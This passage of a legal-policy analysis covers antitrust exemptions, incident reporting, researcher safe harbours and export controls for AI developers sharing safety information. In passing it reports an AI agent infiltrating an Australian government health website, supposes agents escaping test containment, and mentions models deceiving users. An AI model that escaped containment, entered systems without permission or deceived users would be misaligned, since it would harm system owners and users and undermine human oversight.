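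Other officials were sceptical of an exemption but more encouraging about cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported in October that the department was considering updated guidance.

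The officials' model for such guidance is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. It covers technical material such as the signs of an attack, but doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development. A similar statement about AI would probably be enough for exchanges of jailbreaks and test methods, but it would not protect companies that agreed on a delay, because a customer or competitor could still sue them.

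### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress already had a bill that would go further than guidance. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. Its supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

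The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt competitors when they exchange information or assistance about listed AI risks, or agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, theft or distillation by China and three other countries, and loss of human control over AI. A warning that a test environment failed to contain an agent would probably qualify, whereas it is uncertain whether the FMF's own categories cover such a warning.

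The exemption has grown with each version. A May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute covered exchanges of information and assistance. The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* added exchanges aimed at coordinating delays. The July bill also covers the agreements to delay.

The best argument for including delays concerns limited releases, such as Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If three companies have similar models and one releases its model widely, foreign developers can copy that one. If each company independently has an 80 per cent chance of limiting its release, the chance that all three do so is only 51 per cent. An agreement could raise that figure, but it would also look like a restriction on output. The Just Security article similarly argues that companies might be willing to give officials more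 than 30 days to test a new model, but only if their competitors do too. The article is advocacy, written by people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. This could be hard when companies work together against distillation, because stopping copiers protects their revenue as well as the public. Anyone who received the information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

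The safeguards on joint delays have gaps. The companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they start, but they don't need its approval and there is no waiting period. The department can ask a court to stop them if they fail to prove their purpose, or if the delay is likely to increase the risks overall. The notice is exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing and boycotts only in the clause on exchanging information, so a court judging a delay would have to rely on the test of purpose.

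Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Kitson relayed a report that the defence bill included it, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported only an attempt. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final version's contents, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add controls on chip exports. No AI antitrust exemption appears to have become law. Democrats won both houses in November, so if the exemption bill fails this year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with different leaders.

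### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The bill copies much of its approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators, defensive measures or related assistance for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and keeps indicators sent to the federal government out of public records. Officials generally can't use those indicators to take enforcement action against the sender's lawful activities.

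The Act covers only some AI safety information. The internet addresses of people trying to steal a model's weights are fairly clearly cyber threat indicators. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may not be one, because it doesn't necessarily involve breaking into a computer system. A report that a model deceives its users is even further from the Act's purpose.

It is unclear whether the Act is in force in December 2026. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks before reviving it temporarily. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal had been delayed partly by political objections, and that a draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. A company should check the Act's current expiry date before relying on it.

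If the Act has lapsed, sharing threat information has not automatically become illegal. Companies would again rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, which give less certainty than a statutory exemption. This could reduce sharing, because a lawyer who could once approve an exchange under one clause would have to analyse the facts each time.

### When sharing triggers a duty to report

Laws on incident reporting can also discourage companies from sharing, since a warning to a competitor may create evidence that the company should have told the government. California's SB 53, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Suppose a company thinks an agent's odd behaviour in a test was harmless and describes it to other developers. One of them replies that the same behaviour allowed an agent to escape. The first company now has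 reason to think its incident was serious, and the 15 days may have started when it received the reply.

Because of risks like this, the Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting duties make companies share less. It also warns that very broad definitions could bury serious incidents under trivial reports, and that short deadlines may force companies to explain an incident before they understand it.

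These are good reasons to define incidents carefully, but the first warning is weaker for events that meet the legal definition, because a company must report those whether or not it tells a competitor. A company that avoids discussing an event so it won't learn how serious it was is evading the purpose of the law. The FMF's concern is strongest for near misses below the threshold. Legislators could address it by stating that sharing a near miss does not by itself create a duty to report or count as an admission of fault.

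### The Australian case for mandatory reporting

An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website that included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, and concluded that voluntary disclosure was not enough. On 10 November 2026 it released the recommendations of a Rapid Review led by the prime minister's department, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

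One of the review's 18 recommendations was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents involving AI agents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The argument for a legal duty is that the company usually learns about an incident first and has reasons to delay telling the people affected. A voluntary forum of AI companies might not hear about the incident, and even if it did, it would not necessarily tell a foreign government that an agent had entered the government's systems.

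The review's fourth recommendation was to explore protections like Australia's existing limited-use protections for people who disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. These restrict how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. They don't excuse the incident, and an authority may still be able to act on evidence from other sources.

An invented example shows how the two recommendations could work together. Suppose a company faces a A$10 million penalty for an incident that the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering on their own. Without protection, the company pays A$10 million if it reports the incident. If it stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying A$10 million plus a penalty for concealment, which would have to exceed A$90 million before reporting became cheaper. If a limited-use rule gave the authorities only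 a 20 per cent chance of proving the case from other evidence after a report, the expected cost of reporting would fall to A$2 million, and a concealment penalty of just over A$10 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to notify it rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluations. A new regulator would enforce the law. The announcement did not mention limited-use protections, although in October a parliamentary committee had also recommended expanding them. Without them, companies would have a strong reason to report only what the law clearly covers. It is also not yet known how the law will define an incident, which companies it will bind or how quickly they must report.

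A limited-use rule might not protect a company from private lawsuits. If an injured customer could obtain the report and use it in court, the company's lawyers would still advise caution. But full protection from such suits would go too far, because it could deprive victims of the best evidence of what happened. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to a court.

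### Safe harbours for outside researchers

An outside researcher who warns five developers about the same jailbreak has less to fear from antitrust law, because she doesn't sell a competing model. Her legal risk comes from how she found the jailbreak. Most AI companies' terms forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a company could suspend her account or claim that she broke its contract. If her test reached a computer she had no permission to use, she might also have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

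A legal safe harbour protects people from specified penalties if they follow certain rules. For security research, the rules usually require the researcher to avoid harming anyone, access no more data than necessary, and report the flaw privately before publishing it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Like antitrust guidance, the policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors. Because it concerns security flaws, it also may not cover a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

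A company can offer its own safe harbour by promising not to sue or suspend researchers who follow its rules. The promise covers only that company, so the rules should specify whether researchers may tell other developers that the same technique works on their models. To prove that a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, a researcher may have to generate some of them. The rules should therefore also specify when to stop, how to store the output and whom to contact.

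Australia's review recommended exploring protection for vulnerability disclosures as well as incident reports. Such protection could help outside researchers, but not if the eventual law covers only AI companies.

### Export controls and foreign recipients

Holland & Knight lists export controls among the legal risks for companies that cooperate on the pace of AI development. An antitrust exemption would not remove those controls. The rules that complicate sharing with a foreign student also apply between FMF members, for instance when an engineer in San Francisco emails a jailbreak report containing controlled technical information to Google DeepMind's staff in London. Most jailbreak reports probably don't need a licence, but the sender has to check both the contents and the recipient.

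Export controls generally exempt published information. A company can therefore publish a general lesson for readers in Beijing and London, but may need a licence to send a confidential version with controlled details to either city. This gives companies a legal reason to separate the general lesson from the controlled details. Lawyers then have to review only the controlled details.

A recipient's legal status can also change after a verifier has approved the recipient. Lau and colleagues reported that the US Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. American companies generally need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on that list. A yearly check could miss such a change for months, so the sender should check the current list each time it shares controlled material.

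Showing controlled information to foreign researchers can count as an export, even if the material stays on an American server. American policy on chips is also moving towards treating remote use like delivery. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a bill in Congress would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. These measures concern computing power, not safety reports, but an organisation that runs a secure reading system should still get legal advice before admitting foreign users, especially if the material includes weapons tests or details of an unreleased model.
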